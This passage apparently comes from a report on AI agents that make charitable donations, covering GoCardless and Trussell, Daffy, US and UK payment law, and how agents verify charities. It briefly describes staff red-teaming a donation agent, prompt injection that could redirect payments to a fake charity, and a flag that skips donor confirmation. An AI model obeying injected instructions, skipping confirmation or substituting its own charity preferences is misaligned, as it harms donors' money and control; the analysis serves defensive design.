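The Trussell system leaves the model far less to decide, because the charity and the monthly frequency are the same for every donor. The donor picks an amount from a menu that describes how Trussell will use each amount. The agent then opens a form in the chat window, where the donor enters her details and confirms the Direct Debit. GoCardless hosts the form, and the model receives only status updates such as "payer confirmed".

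GoCardless's two accounts from September give different menus of donation amounts. The press release (GoCardless, 2026) lists £5, £10 and £15 a month, while *How we collected the UK’s first agentic account-to-account payment with Trussell* (GoCardless, 2026) adds £20. Neither shows which menu the first donor saw. The shorter menu fits GoCardless's March advice to charities (GoCardless, 2026) to offer three suggested amounts, such as £10, £25 and £50, so that donors don't get stuck choosing.

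The system came out of AI Live Testing, a program in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, works with selected firms while they build and test AI products. Lake reports that GoCardless was one of eight firms in the second cohort. Participation means that the regulator was involved during testing, not that it found the design safe.

In November, GoCardless published *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026). The project began at an internal hackathon, where the first version needed someone to paste in technical IDs by hand and barely checked who had authorized the payment. GoCardless later opened a demo to all its staff and asked them to break it. In almost 400 conversations, employees fed it nonsense text, invented an emergency to get it to obey an illegal request, and posed as colleagues asking for confidential information.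 GoCardless says the agent refused or steered the conversation back to donations each time.

That result is encouraging but limited. The testers were employees, and the company hasn't published the transcripts or a breakdown of the attempts. The tests also focused on misuse and don't show whether ordinary donors understand what they have agreed to, or whether the agent nudges them toward larger amounts.

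The design lessons are more useful because they don't depend on the agent behaving well. GoCardless can't see which AI model a business uses, and the same instructions can lead to different behavior in different models. It still gives every agent written instructions, but its own systems enforce whatever must always happen:

- They tie the amount to a checkout option before the conversation starts, so the model can't change it.
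- They collect the payer's details only through the secure form. One token identifies the business and another covers the payer's session, and the agent holds neither.
- They determine whether the payment setup succeeded, whatever the agent reports.

GoCardless keeps its tools for payers on a separate server from its tools for businesses, to limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. The form needs a screen, so voice-only agents can't use it for now. Businesses with voice-only agents can send a payment link instead.

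This control makes the system less flexible. A donor who wanted to give £12 a month would apparently have to choose another amount or give elsewhere. A general assistant couldn't copy the whole design, because it deals with many charities and can't settle the recipient before the conversation starts. It could still copy the form and the fixed amount once the donor has chosen a charity.

Several details of even this narrow system remain unclear. Lake quotes Mathew Vernon of CDS Global, who asks how the system captures consent, whether it handles Gift Aid, how it matches the donor to an existing record and what happens when a payment fails. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising is preparing guidance on AI. Its policy director, Claire Stanley, said donors need to understand what they are agreeing to and how charities will use their information, according to Civil Society's *UK’s first donation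 made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell*.

In a later FCA test, in November, an agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's in Britain under a standing mandate with spending limits. Trussell's agent has no such authority, so it can't start a second gift unless a donor fills in the form again.

### Daffy and the donor-advised fund

With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends grants from it. She gives up legal control of the money when she contributes it, as the National Center for Family Philanthropy explains in a guide (NCFP, 2026). The sponsor must vet the organizations she recommends and formally approve every grant, though it rarely refuses one. The *Fund Agreement* of Endaoment, one such sponsor, makes the contribution irrevocable and gives the sponsor exclusive ownership of the money.

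For an agent, such a fund is a budget the donor has already set aside. The agent can't spend more than the balance, and the money can only go to eligible charities. An AP2 mandate without a payee list would allow a payment to the hardware store. A sponsor would reject that payment, but it would approve one to either the malaria charity or the children's hospital. If the donor loses confidence in her agent, she can disconnect it, but she can't take back the remaining money.

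Daffy is an American sponsor that runs its funds through an app. Its Quick Donate feature was announced in April 2025 and is older than the other systems described here. According to Daffy's *How does "Quick Donate" work?*, a member types or says something like "Donate $50 to World Central Kitchen", and the software finds the charity and prepares the gift. It can also calculate an amount from "10% of my fund", schedule a gift for later, and make it recurring or anonymous. The member always reviews and confirms the gift before submitting it.

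Quick Donate also uses the member's donation history, balance and preferences. The announcement in FF News, *Daffy is Using AI to Reshape the Future of Charitable Giving*, gives the example "Give $100 to my local school in September". The donor hasn't named the school, so the software has to infer it, perhaps from an earlier gift. An earlier gift is probably a better guide than a model's general preferences, but it would point to the wrong school if the donor's child had changed schools. The donor could catch the mistake on the confirmation screen.

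Members can also connect outside assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT through Daffy's MCP server. Daffy lists nine tools in the server's documentation. Seven look up information, one makes donations and one cancels donations that Daffy hasn't yet paid out. Daffy explains in its overview for agents that it marks the last two as "destructive", and that programs that respect the label ask for the user's approval before running them. Whether a donor is asked to confirm a donation therefore depends on which program she uses.

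Coding agents can use a command-line program instead. It shows the charity's name when asking for confirmation and rejects a mistyped tax number before any money moves. But Daffy notes that an option called "--yes" skips the confirmation. Daffy's instruction file for agents lists that option as required and gives the agent a confirmation procedure to follow instead. Confirmation then depends on whether the model follows its instructions, which is the arrangement GoCardless set out to avoid.

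An agent with a member's key to the system comes closer to standing authority than any of the others. It acts as the member, and Daffy's overview mentions no lower spending limit for agents. If the donor in the example had put $600 into a fund, a faulty agent could recommend giving all of it to one charity in a day, whereas the earlier AP2 mandate would limit the agent to $50 a month. The donor can revoke the key at any time, but she would have to notice the problem first.

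Daffy reviews a donation after the donor approves it. Staff confirm that the charity is in good standing with the IRS and that the gift follows the membership rules, according to Daffy's *How do I donate to charities?*. Daffy explains elsewhere that staff refuse gifts that would buy the donor something, such as tuition, gala tickets or a raffle entry. The review is a second check on eligibility, but it probably wouldn't catch a gift to a legitimate charity that the donor never meant to support, because such a gift breaks none of these rules. The donor could still cancel it before the payout.

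Daffy's family funds have an approval step that could suit agents better. Any member can request a donation, but only the fund's organizers can approve it, according to Daffy's *What actions can members of a family fund take*. An agent connected through an ordinary member's account would presumably have the same limits, so an organizer with a separate account would have to approve each gift. Daffy designed the arrangement for families and doesn't present it as a control on AI.

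PayPal Giving Fund, a charity that passes on donations made through PayPal, also treats the donor's choice as a recommendation. Under its terms, it keeps legal control of the money and may redirect it (PayPal Giving Fund, 2024), so the recipient can change even if an agent fills in every field as the donor wished.

### Who fills each field

A dash means that the company's account of the system doesn't settle the point.

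| Gift field | Fundraise Up, in the chat | Donorbox, in the chat | GoCardless and Trussell | Daffy Quick Donate | Daffy with an outside assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and charity | Donor; agent may propose others | Donor gives the cause; agent proposes the charity | Same for every donor | Donor; software identifies the charity | Donor or agent |
| Campaign or designation | Agent if the match is clear, otherwise donor | Agent proposes, donor confirms | — | — | — |
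| Amount | Donor, from a menu or her own figure | Donor | Donor, from a menu | Donor; software converts percentages | Donor or agent |
| Currency | Donor, or the campaign's default | — | Pounds | US dollars | US dollars |
| Frequency | Always once | — | Always monthly | Donor | — |
| Fee cover | Donor, when the agent asks | — | — | — | — |
| Platform tip | — | — | — | — | — |
| Tax declaration | — | — | — | — | — |
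| Marketing consent | Off | — | — | — | — |
| Funding source | Donor's Link wallet | Donor's Link wallet | Donor's bank account | Donor's fund | Donor's fund |
| Who can stop the payment | Donor, in Link | Donor, in Link | Donor, in the form | Donor, then Daffy | Donor if the program asks her, then Daffy |

None of these systems handles the instruction "Give $50 a month to something that helps children's health" without some change or addition. Fundraise Up's in-chat route can't make the gift monthly. Donorbox's search suits a request that names only a cause, but Holt's account of it covers only a single donation. Quick Donate can set up a recurring gift, but only if the donor names a charity or her history suggests one. An outside assistant connected to Daffy could search for a charity by keyword and make a new $50 donation each month, if something prompted it to run. It would also have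 the most opportunity to apply its own preferences, since it could pick a different charity each time.

### How many people give this way

There are almost no public figures on completed gifts. GoCardless announced one donation. In its October FAQ, Fundraise Up called donations made entirely inside an assistant "still early" and said it lacked the data to predict how many a charity should expect. Most of the growth figures that the companies quote don't count gifts made by agents. For example, the same FAQ cites a finding by the agency Blue State that traffic from AI tools to nonprofit websites is growing by roughly 1,000% a year, from a small base. That traffic includes people who follow a link from ChatGPT and fill in the donation form themselves. Fundraise Up's reports already separate gifts made inside an assistant from those that followed a link, so the company could publish a count.

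## What law and payment rules count as a donor's consent

A wallet approval or a signed mandate is evidence of what a donor agreed to. Contract law, agency law and payment rules determine whether it counts as consent, and who loses the money if it doesn't. Most of these rules predate AI agents that can make payments, so applying them to agents often means reasoning from rules about relatives, merchants and simple ordering software.

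### Whether the agent's act binds its user

The main US law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its term "electronic agent" covers programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, a typical state version, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions.

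The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. They thought the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. They also foresaw that software might learn and act autonomously, and thought courts might then adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a donor can't escape an agreement just by showing that she never saw it. But section 14 concerns contracts, and a plain donation isn't normally a contract, because the donor gets nothing in return. UETA also applies only to business, commercial and governmental dealings, and a personal gift doesn't fit easily into those categories. The act covers her agreement with the wallet company more clearly than the gift itself.

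Under agency law, a human agent's act binds the person represented, called the principal, if the principal agreed to it (actual authority) or behaved in a way that led the other party to reasonably believe so (apparent authority). The principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards (ratification). The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent, but the same concepts can help determine whether a user consented to a donation.

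The malaria charity fits the words "something that helps children's health", so the donor would struggle to deny that she had authorized the gift. A gift to an animal shelter wouldn't fit them, but the shelter would see only a valid payment from her wallet. If she read the receipt and let the next month's payment go ahead, the shelter could argue that she had ratified the first.

Section 10 of UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes. If a donor types $500 instead of $50 into a charity's automated checkout, and the checkout gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid its effect. She must promptly notify the charity, return anything she received and not have benefited from it. The charity can't remove this right in its terms, but it can prevent such claims by adding a confirmation screen. The right covers only errors the donor makes herself. If her own agent enters $500,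 she usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

Britain has no equivalent of section 14. English courts can set aside a gift if the donor made a mistake so serious that leaving the gift in place would be unconscionable, a test the UK Supreme Court set out in Pitt v Holt (2013). A gift to the wrong charity might meet that test, but few donors would sue over £50.

### Authorizing a monthly gift in the United States

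If the donor's $50 a month comes from a bank account or debit card, Regulation E applies. This is the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on it. eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, from the government's online code of regulations, contains the requirements for payments that a consumer authorizes in advance to recur at regular intervals:

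- She must authorize them in a writing that she has signed or "similarly authenticated". Whoever obtains the authorization must give her a copy.
- If a payment will differ from the previous one or from the agreed amount, the charity or the bank must send her written notice at least 10 days ahead. She can choose to hear only about payments outside a set range.
- She can stop a payment by telling her bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before the payment is due. The bank may ask her to confirm an oral request in writing within 14 days.

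"Only the consumer may authorize the transfer", according to CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, and a merchant, for example, can't do it for her. The authorization process should show her identity and her assent, and the terms must be clear and easy to understand.

Suppose the assistant opens the hospital's donation form, selects "monthly", enters her debit card and clicks "authorize". Read literally, the comment invalidates that authorization, because she didn't give it herself. But the same comment lets a charity meet the signature requirement by complying with the federal E-SIGN Act. Under that act, nobody may reject a record merely because an electronic agent helped create it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the record binds.

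If an agent fills in the form after the donor has approved the charity, amount and frequency, the authorization is probably valid, but it probably isn't if the agent decided by itself to make the gift monthly. If the charity fails to get a valid authorization, the charity is in violation, not the donor's bank. The safest design is to have the donor approve the recurring terms herself.

Her instruction could also set a monthly budget and let the agent pick a charity each time. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer counts as preauthorized only if it needs no further action from the consumer, so payments she starts each month from her home computer don't qualify. If the agent is her tool, its monthly payments are arguably her own actions too, and she loses the advance notices and the right to stop payment that come with preauthorized transfers. Otherwise, the payments look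 preauthorized, and she should have authorized them with a signature.

The right to stop payments also works better for a recurring gift to one charity than for an agent that chooses a new charity every month. Once a donor's bank knows she has revoked an authorization, it must block all future payments under it to that payee. But the agent could pay the next charity, so she would have to cut off its access to her account.

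### The Direct Debit Guarantee

In Britain, a monthly gift often runs on Direct Debit, as Trussell's did. Under the Direct Debit Guarantee, which participating banks offer, the charity must notify the donor of any change to the amount, date or frequency, normally 10 working days ahead. The donor can cancel at any time by contacting her bank. If the charity or the bank makes an error in a payment, her bank owes her a full and immediate refund.

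The Guarantee doesn't mention errors by the payer's own agent. If the assistant sets up £50 a month for the malaria charity, and the charity collects £50 on the agreed date, neither the charity nor the bank has made an error. A donor who gets a refund anyway must repay it if the charity asks. The case is harder if the assistant submits an instruction without the donor's knowledge. She could argue that the charity had no valid instruction to collect the money, and the charity could reply that the instruction came from her own software.

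GoCardless argues that bank payments suit agents better than cards do, because the payer can set limits and cancel the mandate. The Guarantee lets a donor cancel and entitles her to notice of changes, but it doesn't cap the amount collected. A newer method, which GoCardless calls Recurring Pay by Bank, does have a cap: the payer lets a company collect varying amounts up to a maximum. *Modernising payment services regulation*, a July 2026 consultation from HM Treasury, proposes a legal right for payment firms to lodge such mandates with banks. That could give a British donor something close to AP2's open mandate, with her bank involved from the start.

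### Subscription rules mostly leave donations out

Consumer law requires subscriptions to have clear terms and easy cancellation, which a monthly donor might also expect. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that required sellers to make canceling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The decision restored the rule's 1973 version, which covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, a company announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer declines.

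The FTC restarted work on its click-to-cancel rule on 11 March 2026 by requesting comments, including on possible exemptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) explains that the 2024 version was still not in effect in May and that the agency was relying on its general powers and a 2010 law on online sales.

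Even the 2024 rule wouldn't have covered charities, because nonprofits fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction. An FTC spokesperson quoted in The NonProfit Times' *New FTC Rules Could Aid Donors In Opting Out* said the rule could cover a for-profit firm hired by a nonprofit, for activities the rule applies to. A similar future rule could cover donation platforms, since many of them are businesses.

State auto-renewal laws tend to depend on whether the payer gets something in return. In Washington, D.C., the law covers a nonprofit's memberships and journal subscriptions but not donations that bring the donor nothing in return, according to the D.C. Bar Pro Bono Center's *D.C.'s New Auto-Renewal Law*. The law firm ZwillGen reached a similar view of California's law when it looked at recurring gifts to Donald Trump's campaign, because the campaign probably wasn't a "business" and didn't offer "goods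 or services".

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also requires that a trader supply goods, services or digital content for a contract to count as a subscription. The Act can therefore cover a charity membership with benefits, but not a plain monthly gift. The donor in the example relies on payment rules for protection.

### Who bears the loss if the agent pays the wrong charity

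Suppose the donor had the hospital in mind, but her assistant uses her debit card to pay the malaria charity. Her bank has to consider whether the transfer was "unauthorized" under Regulation E. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority. The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Federal Reserve's parallel rule in the eCFR has the same exclusion. Under the CFPB's comments, the exclusion covers a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and the consumer is fully liable.

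The word "person" covers humans and organizations. Software isn't listed, but that doesn't help the donor. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment. If the company running the agent counts as the person who paid, she gave that company access. If neither is true, no other "person" initiated the payment, so it still doesn't meet the definition.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, calls this question largely settled in the bank's favor, unless the bank had notice of a revocation or broke its own security procedures. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) is less certain, because banks can also be liable for an "incorrect" transfer, and warns that they may end up covering agents' mistakes. *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper produced with the Consumer Bankers Association, concludes that it is uncertain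 how the existing rules apply to agents. Goodwin's reading fits the text better in this example, because the bank sent $50 to the payee it was supposed to pay, and it is hard to see what it did incorrectly.

If someone obtains a donor's card details by deception, the payment is unauthorized even though she handed them over. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorized when an attacker uses prompt injection to redirect her agent to a fake charity, because the attacker controlled the payment but may never have obtained her details.

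A different rule, Regulation Z, covers credit cards. It treats a payment as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That arguably includes an agent that went beyond its instructions, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Mondaq's republished copy of the Goodwin alert. A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, but a charity doesn't owe its donor goods or services in return for a donation.

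Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her provider. A donor who approves a payment to the malaria charity in her banking app has authorized it, even if she misread the charity's name. If she gave the agent standing authority to donate, the dispute would be over whether her earlier consent covered a charity that the agent chose later. In conventional payments, responsibility lies with the consumer, the payment provider and the merchant, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. The company providing the agent is an additional party, and the 2017 regulations have no special category for it.

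Here is how the $50 gift, or a £50 gift in Britain, would probably fare:

| Problem | US bank account or debit card | US credit card | UK Direct Debit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant chose a charity she didn't have in mind | Her loss, if she gave the assistant access | Probably her loss | No refund if the charity collected as instructed |
| The charity takes 52 without warning | The charity should have given 10 days' notice; she can report an error to her bank | She can dispute the extra 2 | Full refund from her bank |
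| She tells the assistant to stop, and it keeps paying | Her loss until she tells the bank | Depends on whether it still appears to have authority | She can cancel through her bank |

As the last row shows, under Regulation E a donor remains liable for her assistant's donations until she notifies her bank. Donors may miss this because telling the assistant to "stop giving to this charity" feels like canceling.

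If the bank owes her nothing, she can turn to the agent company or the charity. Goodwin sees disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them as the real risk, and the outcome of these disputes will depend heavily on the platform's terms. A charity may refund a small gift as a courtesy. In England and Wales, however, trustees hold a completed gift for the charity's purposes and need a legal ground to return it. If they refund it, the charity must also repay any tax it reclaimed on the gift.

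### Declarations that depend on facts about the donor

Some fields on a donation form, such as the Gift Aid declaration, are statements of fact, and the donor is responsible if they are wrong. Under Gift Aid, a British charity can reclaim 25p for every £1 given by a donor who has paid enough UK income tax or capital gains tax. On a gift of £50 a month, the charity gets another £12.50 a month, or £150 a year. If the donor paid less tax that year than charities reclaim on her gifts, she owes the tax authority the difference.

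An assistant that has seen the donor's payslips might infer that she pays tax. To know whether she has paid enough to cover the Gift Aid claimed, it would also need to know about her other Gift Aid donations, including any she made without the assistant. If it ticked the Gift Aid box on a guess, it could leave her with a bill of up to £150.

British rules let a donor authorize an intermediary to make Gift Aid declarations for the gifts she makes through it during a tax year. A company that runs donation agents might be able to take on this role, so the donor would not need to make a new declaration for each charity. She would still have to understand the tax condition first, and she would remain responsible for any shortfall in tax.

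US political contributions, which aren't charitable gifts, require even more from the donor. Federal law bars contributions from most foreign nationals and federal contractors, and bars people from giving in someone else's name. Campaign forms therefore commonly ask donors to confirm that they are citizens or permanent residents and that the money is their own. An agent with a stored profile could answer most of these questions, but the profile may be out of date, and the campaign would receive the answers as the donor's own statements. An agent should leave these questions blank until the donor answers them.

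### Whether an assistant is a fundraiser

California has regulated charitable fundraising platforms since 2023. Its law covers businesses that use the internet to enable requests for donations, including by listing or naming charities their users can support. A platform must register with the state attorney general and file reports. It may raise money only for charities in good standing and must tell donors about matters such as fees.

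Lawmakers passed the statute in 2021, before chatbots could take payments, but its definition is broad. An assistant that names three children's charities and pays the one the donor picks does much of what a listing website does. Its developer could argue that the assistant is a general tool and that a donation platform such as Donorbox does the fundraising. That argument is stronger if the assistant only passes on a link to a charity the donor named than if it proposes the charity. The law exempts a charity's own platform, so an agent that a charity runs on its own website would probably count as the charity's own fundraising.

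If the law does apply, it gives donors some protection against suspended charities and hidden fees, though not against a value default.

The rules in England and Wales depend more on whether whoever asks for the donation is paid. Someone who asks for donations to a charity in return for a reward can count as a professional fundraiser, who needs a written agreement with the charity and has to tell donors about the payment. An assistant that earns nothing from the charities it suggests may fall outside this definition, but that would be harder to argue for one that takes a commission on each gift.

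### What regulators have said about agents

Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. American donors and banks therefore rely on comments about relatives and co-workers.

British authorities have been more active, though mostly by consulting. In March, the FCA undertook to consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", according to Payment Expert (2026). In its July consultation, the Treasury acknowledged that the payment regulations predate AI and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment,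 who carries the loss?* reports that the government, in its plan for AI in financial services, also names uncertainty over liability and consent as a material barrier.

Authentication is the most immediate conflict. Freshfields (2026) explains that UK and EU rules require payment providers to apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment. That usually means two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Pinsent Masons argues that regulators designed the requirement for payments that people initiate, and that it suits autonomous agents poorly. According to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*, the UK government has confirmed that it will begin removing requirements in this area.

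This change could matter more to donors than the liability rules, because the bank's check is often the last time a person sees the payee and the amount.

The EU's AI Act does little to regulate how an agent chooses a charity. According to Chargeflow, the act does not list shopping agents as a high-risk use, and the same is presumably true of donation agents. The act already requires disclosure of AI, so a European donor may learn that she is dealing with an AI system without learning why it picked a particular charity.

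## Checking that the money reaches the intended charity

A bank rarely owes a donor a refund when her agent pays the wrong charity, so the agent needs to identify the charity correctly before it pays. It has to get from the charity's name to the right account through several records kept by different organizations.

| Link | What can go wrong | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the donor gives | Several charities share it, or the charity's legal name is different | Her answer, once she has seen what each charity does |
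| Legal entity | The project she named raises money through another charity | A statement from the project and from the charity that receives its gifts |
| Registration number | The agent picks up the number of a lookalike | The official register, compared with the charity's own website |
| Current status | The charity has lost its tax exemption or can't raise money in her state | The federal and state registers on the day of the gift |
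| Donation page | Someone else built it | A link from the charity's own website |
| Payee account | It belongs to a platform, a sponsor or an impostor | The payment company's record of the account holder |
| Receipt | It names an intermediary | The legal name and number on the receipt, and the platform's payout record |

### From a name to a number

The US tax authority, the IRS, identifies a charity by the employer identification number (EIN) it assigns. The IRS's online search accepts a name or an EIN. A search by name can miss the right charity because the IRS has legal names and some trading names on file but not popular ones, as it explains in *The Tax Exempt Organization Search Tool*.

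The most useful list in the tool is the Publication 78 data, which covers organizations that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Donors may rely on it when they work out a deduction. It contains only official names, so a charity won't appear under a trading name.

An agent that rejects every charity missing from IRS Publication 78 would exclude some churches, government bodies and local branches that qualify without being listed. Rejecting every organization on the IRS's revocation list would also be a mistake, because organizations stay on it even if the IRS later reinstates their exemption. They lose the exemption automatically if they fail to file their annual return or notice for three years in a row. To confirm that an organization has been reinstated, the agent would have to check Publication 78 or find the organization's reinstatement letter.

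The Fundraising Regulator's *Regulators share tips on giving with confidence to registered charities* (2025) advises donors to check both the name and number of a charity in England and Wales on the Charity Commission's register. Most charities with an income of £5,000 a year or more have to register, so a genuine charity with a smaller income may not be listed.

Many donation platforms get their lists from Candid, whose GuideStar database includes every organization in the IRS's master file. Candid's *Matching your donation with your intention* explains that Candid shares this information objectively and is deliberately not a watchdog. An agent that finds a charity in the IRS master file, in GuideStar and on a donation platform may therefore have found the same IRS approval three times.

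### Two charities called Black Lives Matter

In June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, many people wanted to give to the Black Lives Matter movement. A charity in Santa Clarita, California, had been using the name Black Lives Matter Foundation since 2015. It had no connection with the movement, and its founder, Robert Ray Barnes, said the movement had taken the name from him. BuzzFeed News estimated that donors raised at least $4.35 million for his foundation in the first weeks of June. Of that, $4 million came from companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through Benevity's employee giving system. The platforms froze most of the money before paying it out.

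Suppose a donor had told an agent that month, "Give $50 to Black Lives Matter." A careful agent would have had to do the following:

1. Search by name. This finds the Black Lives Matter Foundation, EIN 47-4143254, which was in good standing with the IRS, so a status check raises no alarm.
2. Compare missions. The foundation wanted to "help bring the police and the community closer together", while the movement wanted to defund the police. The agent should stop here and ask the donor which one she means.
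3. Find out who receives money for the movement. Candid's database had no entry for it, because it raised funds through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts gifts for a project under its own tax exemption. The sponsor was Thousand Currents, EIN 77-0071852.
4. Pay Thousand Currents and enter Black Lives Matter as the designation. Without the designation, the gift might have gone to the sponsor's other work.

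A simple comparison of names would have favored the wrong charity, a foundation whose name closely matched the donor's words. GoFundMe's donation page for the movement, *Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation (via Thousand Currents)*, had the tax number of an organization with a quite different name.

The correct EIN can also change. The movement's own organization, the Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation in Oakland, filed its tax return for the year to June 2024 under EIN 82-4862489. An agent that still used the 2020 number would now pay Thousand Currents. Searching by name has become even riskier, because ProPublica's database of tax returns lists the Oakland organization as *Black Lives Matter Foundation Inc*, which is almost identical to the Santa Clarita charity's former name.

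The number identifies an organization but doesn't show whether it is well run. CharityWatch's *Black Lives Matter Global Network Foundation* (2025) gives the Oakland organization a question mark instead of a normal rating, citing concerns or missing information.

BuzzFeed News also found out how the Santa Clarita foundation got onto so many platforms. GoFundMe used PayPal Giving Fund's list, and PayPal had added the foundation because the IRS had registered it. Bonfire, a site that raises money through clothing sales, relied on Charity Navigator and GuideStar. A smaller platform, Pledgeling, noticed the problem in 2017, when it tried to contact the foundation and got no reply. It added a warning to the foundation's page that several organizations had the same name. In 2020, only three donors there seem to have set up campaigns for the foundation, and they raised $42. Pledgeling's small size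 may explain much of this low activity, but an agent could easily give the same warning.

IRS approval is also weak evidence of a charity's standing in a particular state. In December 2019, California's attorney general ordered the Black Lives Matter Foundation to cease and desist because it hadn't filed annual financial reports. CNN (2020) reported that New York's attorney general ordered it to stop collecting donations there in July 2020. It had never registered as a charity in New York, according to NBC New York's *NY Attorney General Orders Black Lives Matter Foundation to Stop Soliciting Donations*.

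### Lookalike charities and fake appeals

The registers offer even less protection against someone who deliberately registers a misleading name. The IRS approved 76 nonprofits run by one man on Staten Island, according to *IRS failed to catch nonprofit tax fraud* (Star Tribune, 2022), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. One was the "American Cancer Society of Michigan", whose address was a rented mailbox in New York City. The real American Cancer Society had already warned the IRS about him. Former IRS officials said that tax law doesn't forbid sound-alike names and that the agency had no systematic check for a history of fraud. The IRS's fast-track system rejected one application in 2,400.

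Prosecutors alleged that he collected at least $152,000 through 23 of these entities (Brooklyn District Attorney, *Man Indicted for Stealing over $150,000*, 2022). He pleaded not guilty. Donors gave through platforms that let them choose among IRS-approved charities, so he had little need to advertise. An agent searching the same platforms for a cancer charity could have proposed one of his entities.

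An agent that looked up the EIN of the "American Cancer Society of Michigan" would have found an approved nonprofit. To catch the problem, it would have had to get the real society's EIN from that society's website and compare the two. A warning on a charity's record can help later donors. Charity Navigator, which rates charities, has one for the "American Cancer Society of Baltimore", another of the 76.

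Confusion between two working charities can divert even more money. Wounded Warrior Project sued Wounded Warriors Family Support, which also helps injured veterans, over a website that it said attracted gifts meant for the Project. After the site launched, Family Support's donations rose from $1,300 a month to about $87,900, according to Courthouse News. When a court had the site shut down in July 2008, Family Support's donations immediately fell by 56%, while the Project's rose by 29%, according to The NonProfit Times' *Appeals Court Upholds Judgment For Wounded Warrior Project*. That shift is good evidence that many donors had picked the wrong charity. The Project won about $1.7 million, according to FindLaw's *WWP, Inc. v. Wounded Warriors Family Support, Inc., No. 10-1794*.

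Family Support's founder said the site had carried a disclaimer since December 2004. An agent that reads the whole page might notice a disclaimer that a hurried person would skip, but it would also have to recognize that the disclaimer affects the donor's request.

Figures on fake disaster appeals are harder to find. In Britain, the police reporting service Action Fraud recorded 501 reports of charity fraud and losses of more than £2.7 million in the year to October 2023, according to UK Fundraising's *Regulators share safer giving message after charities lose £2.7mn to fraudsters*. The average loss was roughly £5,400 a report, but these figures cover charity fraud in general and are now three years old.

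After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the Charity Commission again advised donors to check the register and to be careful with links in emails. Checking the register exposes an invented charity, but not a fake website that uses a real charity's name and number, because those details will match the register.

### Pages that charities never asked for

A donation page can also show the right name and identification number (EIN) even if the charity doesn't know the page exists. In October 2025, the crowdfunding company GoFundMe created pages for 1.4 million American charities without asking them first, according to a public letter from State Attorneys General (2026) and other charity regulators in 21 states. The president of one small charity, the American Literacy Corporation, learned from a television report that this might have happened to her organization. The page she found included the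 charity's EIN, according to *GoFundMe takes responsibility for creating pages without nonprofits' consent* (Sierra, 2025).

The regulators cited press reports that some pages had the wrong name, logo or charitable purpose, and that GoFundMe had optimized the pages to rank above the charities' own campaigns in search results. An agent that used a search engine to find a donation page could therefore have reached GoFundMe's version first.

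The preset tip to GoFundMe was 16.5% when Sierra checked, though donors reported that it varied. GoFundMe also charged a fee of 2.2% plus 30 cents, which comes to $1.40 on a $50 gift. On the same gift, an agent that left the preset unchanged would have spent $8.25 of the donor's money on a tip she never mentioned.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facing Nonprofit Fury, GoFundMe Reverses Course* (2025) reports that after a week of criticism, GoFundMe apologized, made the pages opt-in and promised to remove the unclaimed ones. It kept basic directory listings. When Sierra checked again after the apology, the 16.5% tip was still preset. The American Literacy Corporation's page was also still up, a week after GoFundMe told the organization's president it would process her removal request right away.

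GoFundMe told Sierra that donations went to the named charity, through PayPal Giving Fund or a payment processor, even if the charity hadn't claimed its page. If so, most of the money probably reached the charity the donor had in mind. The regulators still objected that some pages didn't make clear that the legal recipient was the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. In March 2026, they demanded proof that GoFundMe had removed the unauthorized pages. They also told it to prominently disclose the legal recipient and all fees and tips, and to consider whether the tips should go to the charities.

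The Fundraising Regulator describes a charity's own website as one of the most reliable places to donate. It advises donors who are unsure about a website to confirm the address by contacting the charity another way. An agent could similarly take the web address from the charity's register entry or tax return and follow the donation link on that site.

### Instruction files written for agents

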